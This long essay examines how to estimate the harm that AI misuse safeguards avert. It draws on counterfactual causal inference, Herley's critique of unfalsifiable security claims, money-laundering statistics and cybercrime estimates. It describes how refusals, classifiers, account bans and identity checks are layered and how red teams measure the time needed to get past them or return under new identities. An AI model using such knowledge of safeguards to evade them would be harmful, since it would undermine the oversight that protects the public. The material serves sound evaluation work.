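# Measuring the harm that AI safeguards prevent when nobody can see what would have happened without them

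## What it means to say that a safeguard prevented harm

Companies that offer general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, add safeguards, which are measures that stop or discourage harmful use or stop the system from causing an accident. A few users want help with fraud, hacking or weapons, and systems that can operate a computer sometimes delete the wrong files. Companies and regulators would like to know how much of this harm safeguards prevent, partly because safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research, notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

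All but the last item in the list below follow the hypothetical developer's safeguards in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025).

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline requests that could help someone do serious harm.
- Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous.
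- Account bans cut off users who keep making suspicious requests, and in the worst cases the company also tells the police.
- Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name.
- Limits on agents (AI systems that act by themselves, for instance by running code or spending money) restrict what the system may touch, or require a person's approval before a risky step.

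### A difference between two worlds

Averted harm is the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard, minus the harm that occurred with it:

averted harm = harm without the safeguard − harm with the safeguard

Investigators can look for the harm that occurred with a safeguard in place, though they will miss some of it. The harm without the safeguard belongs to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one stated thing had been different, so no log or police file contains it. Averted harm is therefore always an estimate. For example, a company can count the accounts it banned, but it can only estimate how many crimes the bans prevented.

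Nobody can observe the same person, at the same time, both with and without a treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that things stay the same unless someone interferes, as people do when they flick a switch and conclude that it turned on the light. The second is to give up on measuring the effect on each individual and compare average outcomes between people who are treated and people who are not. Both depend on assumptions that usually cannot be tested, though some are far more plausible than others.

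Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and a Canadian case shows why that alternative needs to be named. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that an automated system flagged the posts, about a dozen employees reviewed them, and the company decided they did not meet its criteria for telling the police. In February 2026 that user became the suspect in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and injured 27. A tally of bans would still include this one, counted the same as any other. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, the province's premier said afterwards that OpenAI had had the opportunity to notify the authorities and potentially prevent the tragedy. The premier was comparing a ban with a ban plus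 a police report, which is a different counterfactual from no ban, and neither can be observed.

OpenAI has since reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline to compare them with. Some of those referrals may have stopped an attack and others may have sent officers to a novelist's home, but the total doesn't distinguish between them.

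The subtraction can also hide harm that a safeguard itself causes. Richens, Beard and Thompson give a medical example in *Counterfactual harm*. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, so the two look equal on average. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. Its net gain of 30 percentage points consists of 40 points of lives saved minus 10 points of lives taken. Safeguards can work like the second treatment. A classifier that blocks an attacker's question about a software flaw may also block the engineer who is trying to fix it, and a proper estimate of averted harm subtracts the damage caused by blocking the engineer.

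### Two baselines

In an invented example, some kind of fraud causes 100 harms a year if a company never releases its AI system, 150 if it releases the system without safeguards, and 110 if it releases it with safeguards.

The safeguards averted 40 harms a year compared with releasing the product without them, but the product with safeguards still caused 10 more harms a year than not releasing it would have. A company could truthfully publish the first figure without mentioning the second.

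The bare-release baseline suits decisions about the safeguards, such as whether a classifier is worth its cost or which measure to drop if the budget shrinks. The no-release baseline suits decisions about whether to release the product at all, so a regulator will usually care about it more. The bare-release figure is misleading for that second decision because it grows with the danger of the underlying system. If the bare system in the illustration had caused 300 harms and safeguards had still held the total to 110, the company could have announced 190 averted harms even though the public would have been no safer.

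Clymer and colleagues distinguish the two. In their method, the developer first estimates the risk if it deploys nothing. It then estimates the risk from a version of the assistant that answers every request, and how much safeguards reduce that risk. The final output is the risk with safeguards minus the risk with no deployment, which in the illustration would be 10, not 40.

In debates about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the comparison with no release is usually called "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing it and found existing research insufficient to show how much such models added to the risk from older technology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still reported that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically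 with tools already available. Companies' own rules differ in whether they specify a comparison. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the levels of hacking ability at which leading developers promise extra protection. Google DeepMind's threshold specifies a counterfactual, a world "without generative AI". OpenAI's two thresholds specify none, and Anthropic's current policy had no hacking threshold.

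Even DeepMind's wording, which describes a world without generative AI, differs from the no-release baseline. If one company withholds one system, people can still use its competitors' systems and the free models they have already downloaded. In a world without generative AI, they would have none of these. The better the alternatives are, the more of the harm would occur without the release, and the less any single release adds.

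### Attempts, success and loss

To estimate harm in any of these worlds, analysts usually break it into factors:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

"Expected" here means the average over many possible years. Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to each route of attack, then add the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the same three terms but split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. They also break the chance of success into the steps an attack requires, each with its own probability.

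The next table fills in the invented example, with every success causing exactly one harm.

| Illustrative world | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 800 | 12.5% | 100 |
| Bare release | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| Release with safeguards | 880 | 12.5% | 110 |

Identity checks and the prospect of a police report reduce the number of attempts. Refusals and classifiers lower the chance that an attempt succeeds by withholding a step the attacker needs. The loss from each success falls when a company spots an operation early, or when an agent that has gone wrong can spend only $50 before someone must approve the next payment. One safeguard often has several of these effects. Clymer and colleagues model safeguards as increasing the time a novice needs to get useful answers, and novices differ in how much time they will spend. A classifier that adds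 a month for everyone makes success less likely for those who persist and leads others to drop the idea.

The people whom safeguards block or deter fall into four groups: those who would have done harm and now do none, those who would have failed anyway, those who turn to another tool, and those who never try. Suppose that, with safeguards in place, the company logs 300 blocked attempts. At the bare-release success rate of 15%, 45 of them would have succeeded. The other 255 would have failed anyway, because the person lacked money or skill, or lost interest. Suppose also that 23 of the 45 who would have succeeded go to another tool and do the same harm there, which is called displacement. Blocking has then averted 22 harms. Another 120 people who would have used the bare system never try. At the same 15% success rate, deterring them averts 18 more harms, which brings the total to the 40 harms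 prevented.

The company's log shows 300, more than seven times the harm averted, but it omits the people who were deterred, who would have caused nearly half of that harm. Adjusting the count downward for failures and displacement would correct the overcount but still leave these people out. The true figure could be far below 40 with weaker deterrence or above 300 with stronger deterrence, and the log would still show 300.

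Displacement is easy to picture. de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, notes that malicious users can migrate to other models after a ban, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes operators who already use different models for different stages of their work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, shows that in theory even easily removed safeguards can be worth having, because they deter opportunists who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Whether they are worth having on balance depends on how much they also slow down defenders. The share of misuse they deter is a parameter in the model that still has to be measured.

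### The precedent in banking

Private firms have watched their customers for hidden crime before. Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money. Most large sums eventually pass through banks, so governments have made banks do much of the detection. A bank must establish who its customers are, and it monitors their transactions for unusual patterns, such as large cash deposits from a small café. When it suspects crime, it sends a suspicious activity report to a government agency, which analyses the reports and passes some to investigators.

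The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 first required banks in the United States to keep customer records and report certain transactions. International standards came two decades later. The leaders of the G7 countries and the president of the European Commission set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989, and its first report (FATF 1990) made 40 recommendations on laws, banks and cooperation between states. FATF last amended the current version of the standard (FATF 2012) in June 2026, and each country carries it out through its own measures.

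More than 35 years of monitoring by banks have not produced a good estimate of how much crime it prevents. Levi, Reuter and Haliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, found minimal effort to evaluate how well any of the measures achieved their goals, and no credible estimates of most of the harms they were supposed to avert. If anything, this makes the banking record more useful for AI, since it shows what happens when a monitoring system grows for decades without such an estimate.

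Safeguards against AI misuse closely resemble those used by banks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag an account, trained staff review it, and the company bans the user if the rules require it and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic has a team that looks for hidden operations among its customers and shares intelligence with the authorities. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company also tries to judge how much more harm these groups did with AI than they would have done without it, which is in effect a counterfactual estimate. Some of the resemblance is deliberate. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that firms renting out computing power for AI adopt banks' identity checks.

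Banks are legally required to report suspicions, but the law treats AI providers differently. De Mello Barreto wrote in March 2025 that American AI providers had legal ways to pass on threats but no clear obligation to, and CIPPIC described a similar gap in Canada after Tumbler Ridge. In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced a bill that would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving violence, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*. Mistakes may also do more harm than in banking, because a conversation with a chatbot can expose thoughts that a bank statement would not. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, warns in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that mandatory reporting would leave the police to sort real threats from false positives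 and could stop people from confiding in a chatbot at all.

Two other differences matter more for estimating averted harm, and they have opposite effects. The first is that AI companies can experiment in ways that banks cannot. A developer can put the same dangerous request to the same model with the safeguards on and then off, which comes close to Holland's light switch. It can also pay a red team to try to get past the safeguards and measure how long that takes. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the red team's accounts open and adding a time penalty for each ban they would have received, while a second team measures how long it takes to get back in under a new identity. Such tests can show before release how a safeguard changes an answer or the effort needed to get one, but not how many people outside the laboratory would have tried or what they would have done with the answer.

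The other difference is that banks have an easier measurement problem, because laundering goes on all the time and there is at least something to measure, however badly. Murray and colleagues report a shortage of data on harms that can be traced to AI at all. For biological weapons, the main evidence is that there have been no attacks in recent years, which puts an upper limit on the risk but doesn't show much about how far below that limit it is. If no such attacks happened before or after a safeguard was introduced, the record looks the same whether the safeguard was essential or useless.

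## Stating the claim so that it could turn out false

When a company says its safeguards prevent misuse, there may be no event that could prove it wrong. Computer security has had this problem for decades. Companies and government agencies told people to pick complicated passwords, change them every few months and never write them down, but hardly anyone checked whether people who followed this advice got hacked less often. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traced the problem to the logic of the claims.

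### Why security measures pile up

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that people can observe a security failure but not lasting security, because lasting security includes a future that has not happened. If a thief guesses a password and empties a bank account, the password was not secure, but if nothing happens, the password may be secure or no thief may have tried it yet. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but that does not show the password would be safe in year 16.

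Nobody can refute a claim of the form "security requires X". To refute "a password needs at least eight characters to be secure", for example, someone would have to produce a secure password with fewer than eight, and nobody can establish that any password is secure. The claim that a measure is enough for security can be refuted, because one successful attack would show it to be false.

A new attack can therefore justify adding a measure, but no observation can prove an old one unnecessary, so mistakes accumulate. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a strong, different password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 places of pi. Without data to support any of the measures, nobody can rank them by importance either. Herley also cites a survey of 231 security experts whose opinions varied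 greatly about which advice mattered most.

Suppose a company claims that its classifiers are necessary for preventing a biological attack. Years without an attack would fit that claim, but so would an attack, since the company could conclude that it needed more classifiers.

A more cautious company might say only that security is improved by a measure. Herley considers this version as well, by imagining a comparison between people who use the measure and people who don't. If the users fare better, the claim holds, and if they fare worse, it fails. The difficulty comes when the two groups fare about the same, because a defender of the measure then has three respectable excuses:

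- The measure may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks.
- Attackers adapt. They may have ignored a weakness only because they had a cheaper way in.
- The harm may be too rare to show up. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a comparison would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

Each excuse is sometimes correct. But if finding no difference never counts against a measure, nobody can ever show that a useless measure is useless. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that finding none under those conditions refutes the claim. The conditions have to be precise. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because anyone can say afterwards that the attacker was not motivated enough.

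### What a deadline fixes

Herley's proof depends on predictions having no deadline. He acknowledges that a prediction that something will happen cannot be refuted "unless an interval is specified". Nobody can refute "Short passwords will be guessed", for example, because the guessing could always happen later. But "Thieves will guess at least 1% of this retailer's six-letter passwords by the end of next year" is false if they have guessed fewer than 1% by then.

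Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested a security claim of this second kind in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, which studied more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. The organisation sent them ten simulated scam emails and randomly chose who would get training after clicking on a bad link. Training cut the average failure rate by only 2%. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%, so without an untrained control group, a switch to emails that were easier to spot would have looked like successful training. The experiment measured clicks on simulated emails, and a claim about real break-ins would need other evidence.

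People do sometimes argue successfully for dropping a security measure. Herley uses regular password changes as an example of advice without a testable justification. In the slides for *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford's best guess at the rule's origin, which is that some military contractors roughly calculated that their mainframe would take several months to try every possible password. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, now forbid organisations to require periodic changes unless there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. They also forbid rules requiring a mixture of character types.

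Researchers tested the assumption behind the rule that passwords must be changed regularly, so nobody had to prove that secure systems can do without the changes. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, by Herley and van Oorschot, describes an experiment in which many new passwords were easy to guess from the ones they replaced. Changing a password achieves little if an attacker who has the old one can guess the new one. Herley's ratchet is therefore weaker in practice than in logic, though reversing it took decades in this case.

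In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reply to Herley and van Oorschot that falsification is an outdated standard, since working scientists rarely deal in statements that a single observation can overturn. They prefer to ask whether a generalisation has good evidence behind it, and they accept case studies, natural experiments and knowledge of mechanisms alongside randomised trials. The password story partly supports them, because it relied on evidence about a mechanism. Their reply is a good reason not to insist on one decisive test for AI safeguards. But it does not excuse a company that cannot name any evidence that would lower its confidence, which was Herley's practical complaint. He explicitly declined to take a side on whether falsifiability defines science.

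Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, accepts that no defence is permanently effective and proposes improving defences through counterexamples, by repeatedly finding a way past a defence and then repairing it. Red teams already do this for AI companies. The method finds safeguards that are too weak, but it has no step for finding safeguards that do nothing, so on its own it would keep adding safeguards without removing the useless ones.

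Stating the period, population and quantity therefore removes the problem of the endless future, but two problems remain. Nobody can observe the world without the safeguard, however precise the claim is. Rare harms also make claims hard to test, especially claims about the worst harms.

### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose that an AI system without safeguards would have a 2% chance each year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, and that safeguards cut this risk by 90%, to 0.2%. The public would face the same 0.2% annual risk if the system's risk without safeguards were only 0.2% and the safeguards did nothing. The table adds a third possibility, in which the system is dangerous and the safeguards are useless. All the figures are illustrative.

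| Illustrative hypothesis | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system, good safeguards | 2% a year | 0.2% a year | 98.0% |
| Safer system, useless safeguards | 0.2% a year | 0.2% a year | 98.0% |
| Dangerous system, useless safeguards | 2% a year | 2% a year | 81.7% |

The first two hypotheses predict the same record, so no number of years without an attack can distinguish them. An attack would not distinguish them either, because both hypotheses make one equally likely.

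Quiet years do count against the third hypothesis, but slowly:

0.998¹⁰ ÷ 0.98¹⁰ = 0.980 ÷ 0.817 ≈ 1.2

Ten years without an attack favour good safeguards over useless ones by about 1.2 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end the decade about 55% confident that the safeguards were good. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 165 years without an attack, during which the AI system, its users and its safeguards would all have to stay the same. One year with an attack would shift the odds by a factor of 10 towards the safeguards being useless.

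When harms are more frequent, investigators can estimate their rate sooner, but they still can't distinguish between the first two hypotheses. If a company's records show 110 frauds a year, the safeguards may be preventing 40 of the 150 that would otherwise occur, or there may be 110 with or without them. To tell which is true, investigators need evidence about what happens when the safeguard is missing.

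From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic accidentally ran the platforms where contractors rate and test its models without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. One of the company's models later searched them all and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

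This is decent evidence that the classifiers had not been preventing a large number of attempts by contractors. It is much weaker evidence about whether the public needs them. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, though often poorly, and would-be attackers may be very rare. If one user in a million seriously tried to build such a weapon each year (an illustrative rate), the expected number among 50,000 people over 11 months would be about 0.05. Both a believer in the classifiers and a sceptic would therefore have expected to find none.

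### Claims that every result confirms

Before the contractor review began, nobody had published a figure for how much misuse it should find if the classifiers mattered, so neither finding a serious attempt nor finding none would have counted against the classifiers. If the reviewers had found one, it would have shown why Anthropic needs classifiers. They found none, and the company could reasonably say that the gap had done no harm.

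The same thing can happen with routine statistics. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for attempted fraud this year. If it bans 1,500 next year, it can credit better detection, and if it bans 600, it can credit deterrence. Either explanation may be right, but a company that chooses between them after seeing the count will always have a success to report. Herley and van Oorschot recall that the philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint about Freudian analysis, whose followers seemed able to explain any observation with their theory.

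A company can make a claim of deterrence testable by stating beforehand what else it expects to see if fraud attempts have fallen, and what it expects if detection has got worse. For example, its red team could open 100 disguised fraud accounts every quarter and record how many the system catches. If bans fall while the system keeps catching the same share of planted accounts, real attempts have probably fallen, though the fraudsters may have gone to a competitor. If the system also catches fewer planted accounts, detection has probably got worse, and the company should not attribute the fall in bans to deterrence. The planted accounts have to resemble current fraud, because a system can keep catching old methods while missing new ones.

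Published safety policies can similarly leave a company free to choose its safeguard tests later, which lets it choose ones it expects to pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one company's framework for listing only "potential" tests of its safeguards and for not describing what evidence would be sufficient.

### Writing a claim that could fail

Asked what security managers should do, Herley advised them to describe what it would take to convince them that they were wrong, in IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017). For a claim about averted harm, that means writing down six things before anyone collects the results:

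1. The harm, as an event that someone could count. "A person loses money to a scam" works better than "misuse".
2. The population in which the harm would occur, such as customers in one country or the targets of certain criminal groups.
3. The period, with a first and last day.
4. The baseline, usually bare release or no release.
5. The quantity, preferably as a range. A company that promises only to "reduce" fraud has kept its promise if it stops one case in a million.
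6. The observation that would count against the claim, together with who will look for it and when. It should be something they would probably see if the claim were false.

Outside reviewers can also check the last item. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" risk rating (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes operations in seven areas, including fraud, hacking and biological misuse, that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. It states, "In each case, we disrupted the activity". According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, disrupting an operation means banning the accounts involved and so cutting off access to Claude. Under that definition, the statement is modest and could turn out false, for instance if one of the accounts still worked, but it is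 not a claim about how much harm the bans prevented.

Readers may infer a claim about prevented harm even when none is made. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had blocked research "that could have led to biological weapons". It also quoted the company's warning that its cases "aren't typical misuse", which is a good reason not to extrapolate a total from them.

If Anthropic did want to claim averted harm, it could start with the scams, because scams have victims who complain. With invented figures, the claim might read:

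> Between December 2025 and August 2026 we banned the accounts of 20 scam operations. We estimate that the bans cut the number of people these operations defrauded over the following 90 days by 30% to 60%, compared with leaving the accounts open and keeping every other safeguard. We will withdraw this estimate if complaints linked to the operations' known websites and payment accounts fall by less than 15%, relative to complaints about similar scams that did not use Claude.

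The gap between 15% and 30% allows for chance, since many victims never complain. If the scammers moved to another model within a week and carried on, complaints would hardly fall, and this displacement would rightly count against the company. The weak point is the word "similar", because scammers who use Claude may differ from those who don't.

No such claim would work for the biological cases, where the company could wait 165 years for evidence. It could instead make a claim about an earlier step, for example that novices take a median of one week to get a useful answer without classifiers and at least eight weeks with them. A trial could refute that within months. The company would still be assuming that slowing novices down leads to fewer attacks, and it should say so. Herley makes the same point about passwords. If "more secure" means "takes more guesses to crack", a cracking program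 can confirm that one password is more secure than another, but this does not show that its owner is less likely to be robbed.

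## Estimating how much harm would occur anyway

A safeguard that halves losses from scams averts $50 million if scammers would otherwise have stolen $100 million, and $5 billion if they would have stolen $10 billion. An estimate of averted harm therefore needs a base rate, which is how often an attempt or harm occurs in a stated population and period, and usually an average loss. When criminals hide what they do, the base rate is often the weakest part of the calculation. For example, official documents have used weak estimates of money laundering for decades.

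### Where "2 to 5% of world GDP" came from

Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave the most widely quoted figure for money laundering, 2 to 5% of world GDP, in a speech to FATF in Paris (*Address by Michel Camdessus*, 1998). He said this "would probably be a consensus range", but did not say who had reached the consensus or how. He also said that the IMF could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures and that FATF certainly had a better evaluation.

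FATF did have an estimate, from the late 1980s. Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a report for the United Nations drugs and crime office, describe the steps:

1. Drug sales in the United States and Europe came to about $124 billion a year.
2. Criminals laundered between two-thirds and 70% of that, or about $85 billion.
3. Drug money was a quarter of all laundered money, so the total was $340 billion, or 2% of world GDP.

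Only the first figure drew on information about a market. The other two steps were assumptions, and the last one quadrupled the total. Pietschmann and Walker also reproduce estimates of illegal income in the United States in 1990, in which drugs account for about a fifth of that income if it includes tax evasion and 47% if it doesn't. FATF's total would have been about $180 billion (1% of world GDP) if drugs had made up 47% of laundered money, and $850 billion (5%) if they had made up 10%.

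The number then circulated without the calculation behind it. Peter Quirk, an adviser at the IMF, wrote in *Finance & Development* (1997) that estimates of underground economies varied widely, from 4% to 33% of GDP for the United States alone, and that people had come to rely on "consensus" numbers instead. His example was a 1994 newspaper report in which British and American officials put laundering at $500 billion a year, about 2% of world GDP. The newspaper gave no basis for the figure, and Quirk thought it might be an informal update of FATF's. If so, the lower end of the range that Camdessus gave FATF came from FATF's own guess.

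From 1996 to 2000, FATF held expert meetings and workshops with the main national and international bodies to try to find something better. The attempt failed, and Peter Reuter, an economist who worked on the final study, later admitted that this was mainly because the data did not exist. FATF then recommended that each country estimate its own criminal income and how much of it was laundered, but only a few did.

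In 2011, Pietschmann and Walker instead pooled 19 existing estimates of criminals' worldwide income, which ranged from 0.9% to 9.5% of world GDP. The average was 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 4.4%. They estimated that $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of world GDP, was available for laundering in 2009.

The interval shows only how closely the 19 figures agree with one another, not how accurate they are. The figures were also not independent. Six came from one economist, Friedrich Schneider, who had produced one for each year from 2001 to 2006, and Pietschmann and Walker extended his series to 2009 to make a seventh. Counting one author seven times hardly changes the average, but it makes the interval too narrow. Pietschmann and Walker also assumed that criminals launder about 70% of their income, based on a handful of figures from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States and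 on FATF's own assumption from the 1980s. They described this sample as very small and biased.

The total depends as much on definitions as on data. Pietschmann and Walker get about 1% of world GDP when they count only the proceeds of transnational crime, such as drug trafficking and counterfeiting. If they added laundering linked to tax and customs offences, the total would approach 5% and might exceed it. Neither total measures harm. They report research that puts the social and economic costs of drug abuse at twice traffickers' income from it, and at three times in Britain and the United States.

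People who repeated the 2 to 5% range dropped its caveats. A working paper by Fabre (2005) attributes it to the IMF in one sentence and calls it "facts" in the next. A UN Information Service press release announcing the UN's 2.7% estimate, *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011), called the result consistent with a range "previously established" by the IMF. *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* (2025), in the Australian accounting magazine Public Accountant, converted the range into $800 billion to $2 trillion for 2025. Fabre had given the same dollar figures for 1998, but the world economy had grown so much by 2009 that 2 to 5% of it was already $1.2 trillion to $2.9 trillion. Levi and colleagues concluded that no credible estimate of the total amount laundered exists for the world or for any country.

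### Measuring one channel at a time

The United Kingdom has the same difficulty measuring money laundering. Its National Crime Agency puts the total at "hundreds of billions" of pounds. *Measuring the Scale of UK Money Laundering* (2026), a note from the Joffe Trust, a British charity, calls that figure too broad. It summarises a discussion among specialists, some of whom thought the total might be impossible to measure. The data don't exist, the assumptions used instead are very wide, and two countries may each count the same money as it passes through.

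The Joffe Trust sees more promise in measuring particular channels, such as corrupt purchases of property or imports of illegal timber, and seeing how each changes when the rules do. Researchers at the EU Tax Observatory have tried this for British property, using rules that reveal companies' real owners. A government could learn something about such a rule by comparing how much suspect money went into London houses before and after it, even without knowing how much money criminals launder in Britain.

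The drawbacks are that nobody can add the channels up to get a national total, and that criminals may respond to a rule by moving to a channel that nobody is watching. The Joffe Trust also cites Matthew Collin's warning, in a 2019 review, that researchers tend to measure the channels they have data on, which may not be the ones that matter most. An AI company would be similarly tempted to study the kinds of misuse that its own logs record best.

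### What a 0.1% success rate leaves out

Critics of money-laundering controls often divide the money that authorities seize by the money that criminals make. Ronald Pol, a financial crime researcher, roughly estimated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, a success rate of 0.1% (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021). Raymond Baker, founder of the campaign group Global Financial Integrity, reached the same percentage for the United States in the 1990s by comparing seizures of about $250 million a year with an estimated $250 billion of dirty money entering the country.

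The success rate's numerator comes from official records, but its denominator is one of the totals described above, so the rate depends heavily on which total a critic picks. The table shows Pol's $3 billion divided by his own total and by three of the UN's totals for 2009.

| Estimate of criminals' money | Size | $3 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Pol's total for criminal funds | $3 trillion | 0.10% |
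| UN, all criminal income | $2.1 trillion | 0.14% |
| UN, all money available for laundering | $1.6 trillion | 0.19% |
| UN, money available for laundering from transnational crime only | $580 billion | 0.52% |

The police could appear five times as effective without seizing any more money. Published figures differ even more, because agencies also count different things in the numerator. Public Accountant quotes a UN figure of 0.1% for the share of illicit transactions that authorities seize or freeze, and a figure of about 2% from Europol, the EU's police agency, for the share of criminal proceeds that they confiscate. Since these are different measures, they do not show that European police are 20 times as effective as police elsewhere.

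All the published shares are small, however. In an earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol used the share seized as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness and judged the present system almost completely ineffective at disrupting serious crime. But controls may also deter people from crimes whose proceeds would be hard to spend, and money that criminals never make is counted in neither the amount seized nor the total proceeds of crime.

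Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals would launder $4 trillion a year without controls. With controls, they launder $3 trillion, of which the authorities seize $3 billion. The success rate, measured as the share of laundered money seized, is only 0.1%, although the controls have prevented a quarter of the laundering. The rate would also be 0.1% if the controls had prevented nothing and criminals would have laundered $3 trillion anyway. It could fall as controls improved if the clumsiest launderers gave up first, leaving the authorities with fewer easy seizures.

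Pol's critics can't assume that deterrence is large, though. Kathryn Westmore, who studies financial crime at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Public Accountant that laundering does not appear substantially harder for criminals than it was before the rules. Researchers could check this by tracking the commission that professional launderers charge, which ought to rise if their work becomes riskier. But even a large rise might have little visible effect on crime. Reuter and Edwin Truman calculated that the high-level dealers who need laundering take no more than 25% of the retail price of cocaine and heroin. If the cost of laundering doubled from 5% to 10% of their income, the street price would rise by only about 1.25%.

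Pol's argument about costs is stronger. He estimates that the rules cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion a year. Comparing that with the $3 billion seized is unfair, since the rules exist to reduce crime and not to raise money. But if every dollar of criminal income did $2 of harm, as the UN report suggests for drugs, the rules would have to prevent about $150 billion of criminal income a year to pay for themselves, which is 5% of Pol's own total. The share seized doesn't show whether they prevent that much, because that depends on how much criminal income there would be without the rules.

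### A baseline for cybercrime

Victims of fraud and hacking notice their losses, so these crimes should be easier to measure than laundering. They also matter more directly to AI companies, several of which have promised extra protection if their systems could greatly increase the damage. In *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of the research organisation GovAI tried to establish how much damage there already is.

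Lukosiute and colleagues collected 27 estimates of all or part of the total. Only seven came directly from their sources, and the researchers derived the other 20 from other people's data. Estimates in circulation ran from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. One model published by the RAND Corporation in 2018 reached $22.5 trillion, more than a fifth of world GDP, partly because it applied the losses in a database of serious incidents to every business in the same industry. Another RAND model counted all of a company's assets as exposed, including physical assets such as cornfields. Lukosiute and colleagues treat these as estimates of what could be lost in theory.

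Their own figure combines three kinds of data:

| Part of the total | Where the data come from | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Money stolen from individuals | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults | $200 billion |
| Businesses' losses and the cost of responding | A 2025 British government survey of 2,180 businesses | $200 billion |
| Spending on prevention | Market researchers' figures for the security industry | $100 billion |

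The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It leaves out harder-to-measure costs, such as stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

The business figure shows how much such a total depends on judgement. In the British survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 per business, including those that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this average by 3 to allow for other incidents in the same year, by 1.4 million British businesses with employees, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is roughly $180 billion, which they round up to $200 billion.

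The researchers call the multiplier of 3 a subjective judgement. If the worst incident accounted for all of a business's losses, the world figure would be about $60 billion. Businesses that reported any attack had about 20 a year on average, and if every one were as bad as the worst, the figure would be about $1.2 trillion. The researchers think the truth is nearer the low end, because a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage. Multiplying by the size of the world economy is also questionable, since it assumes that Indonesia has as much crime per dollar of GDP as Britain.

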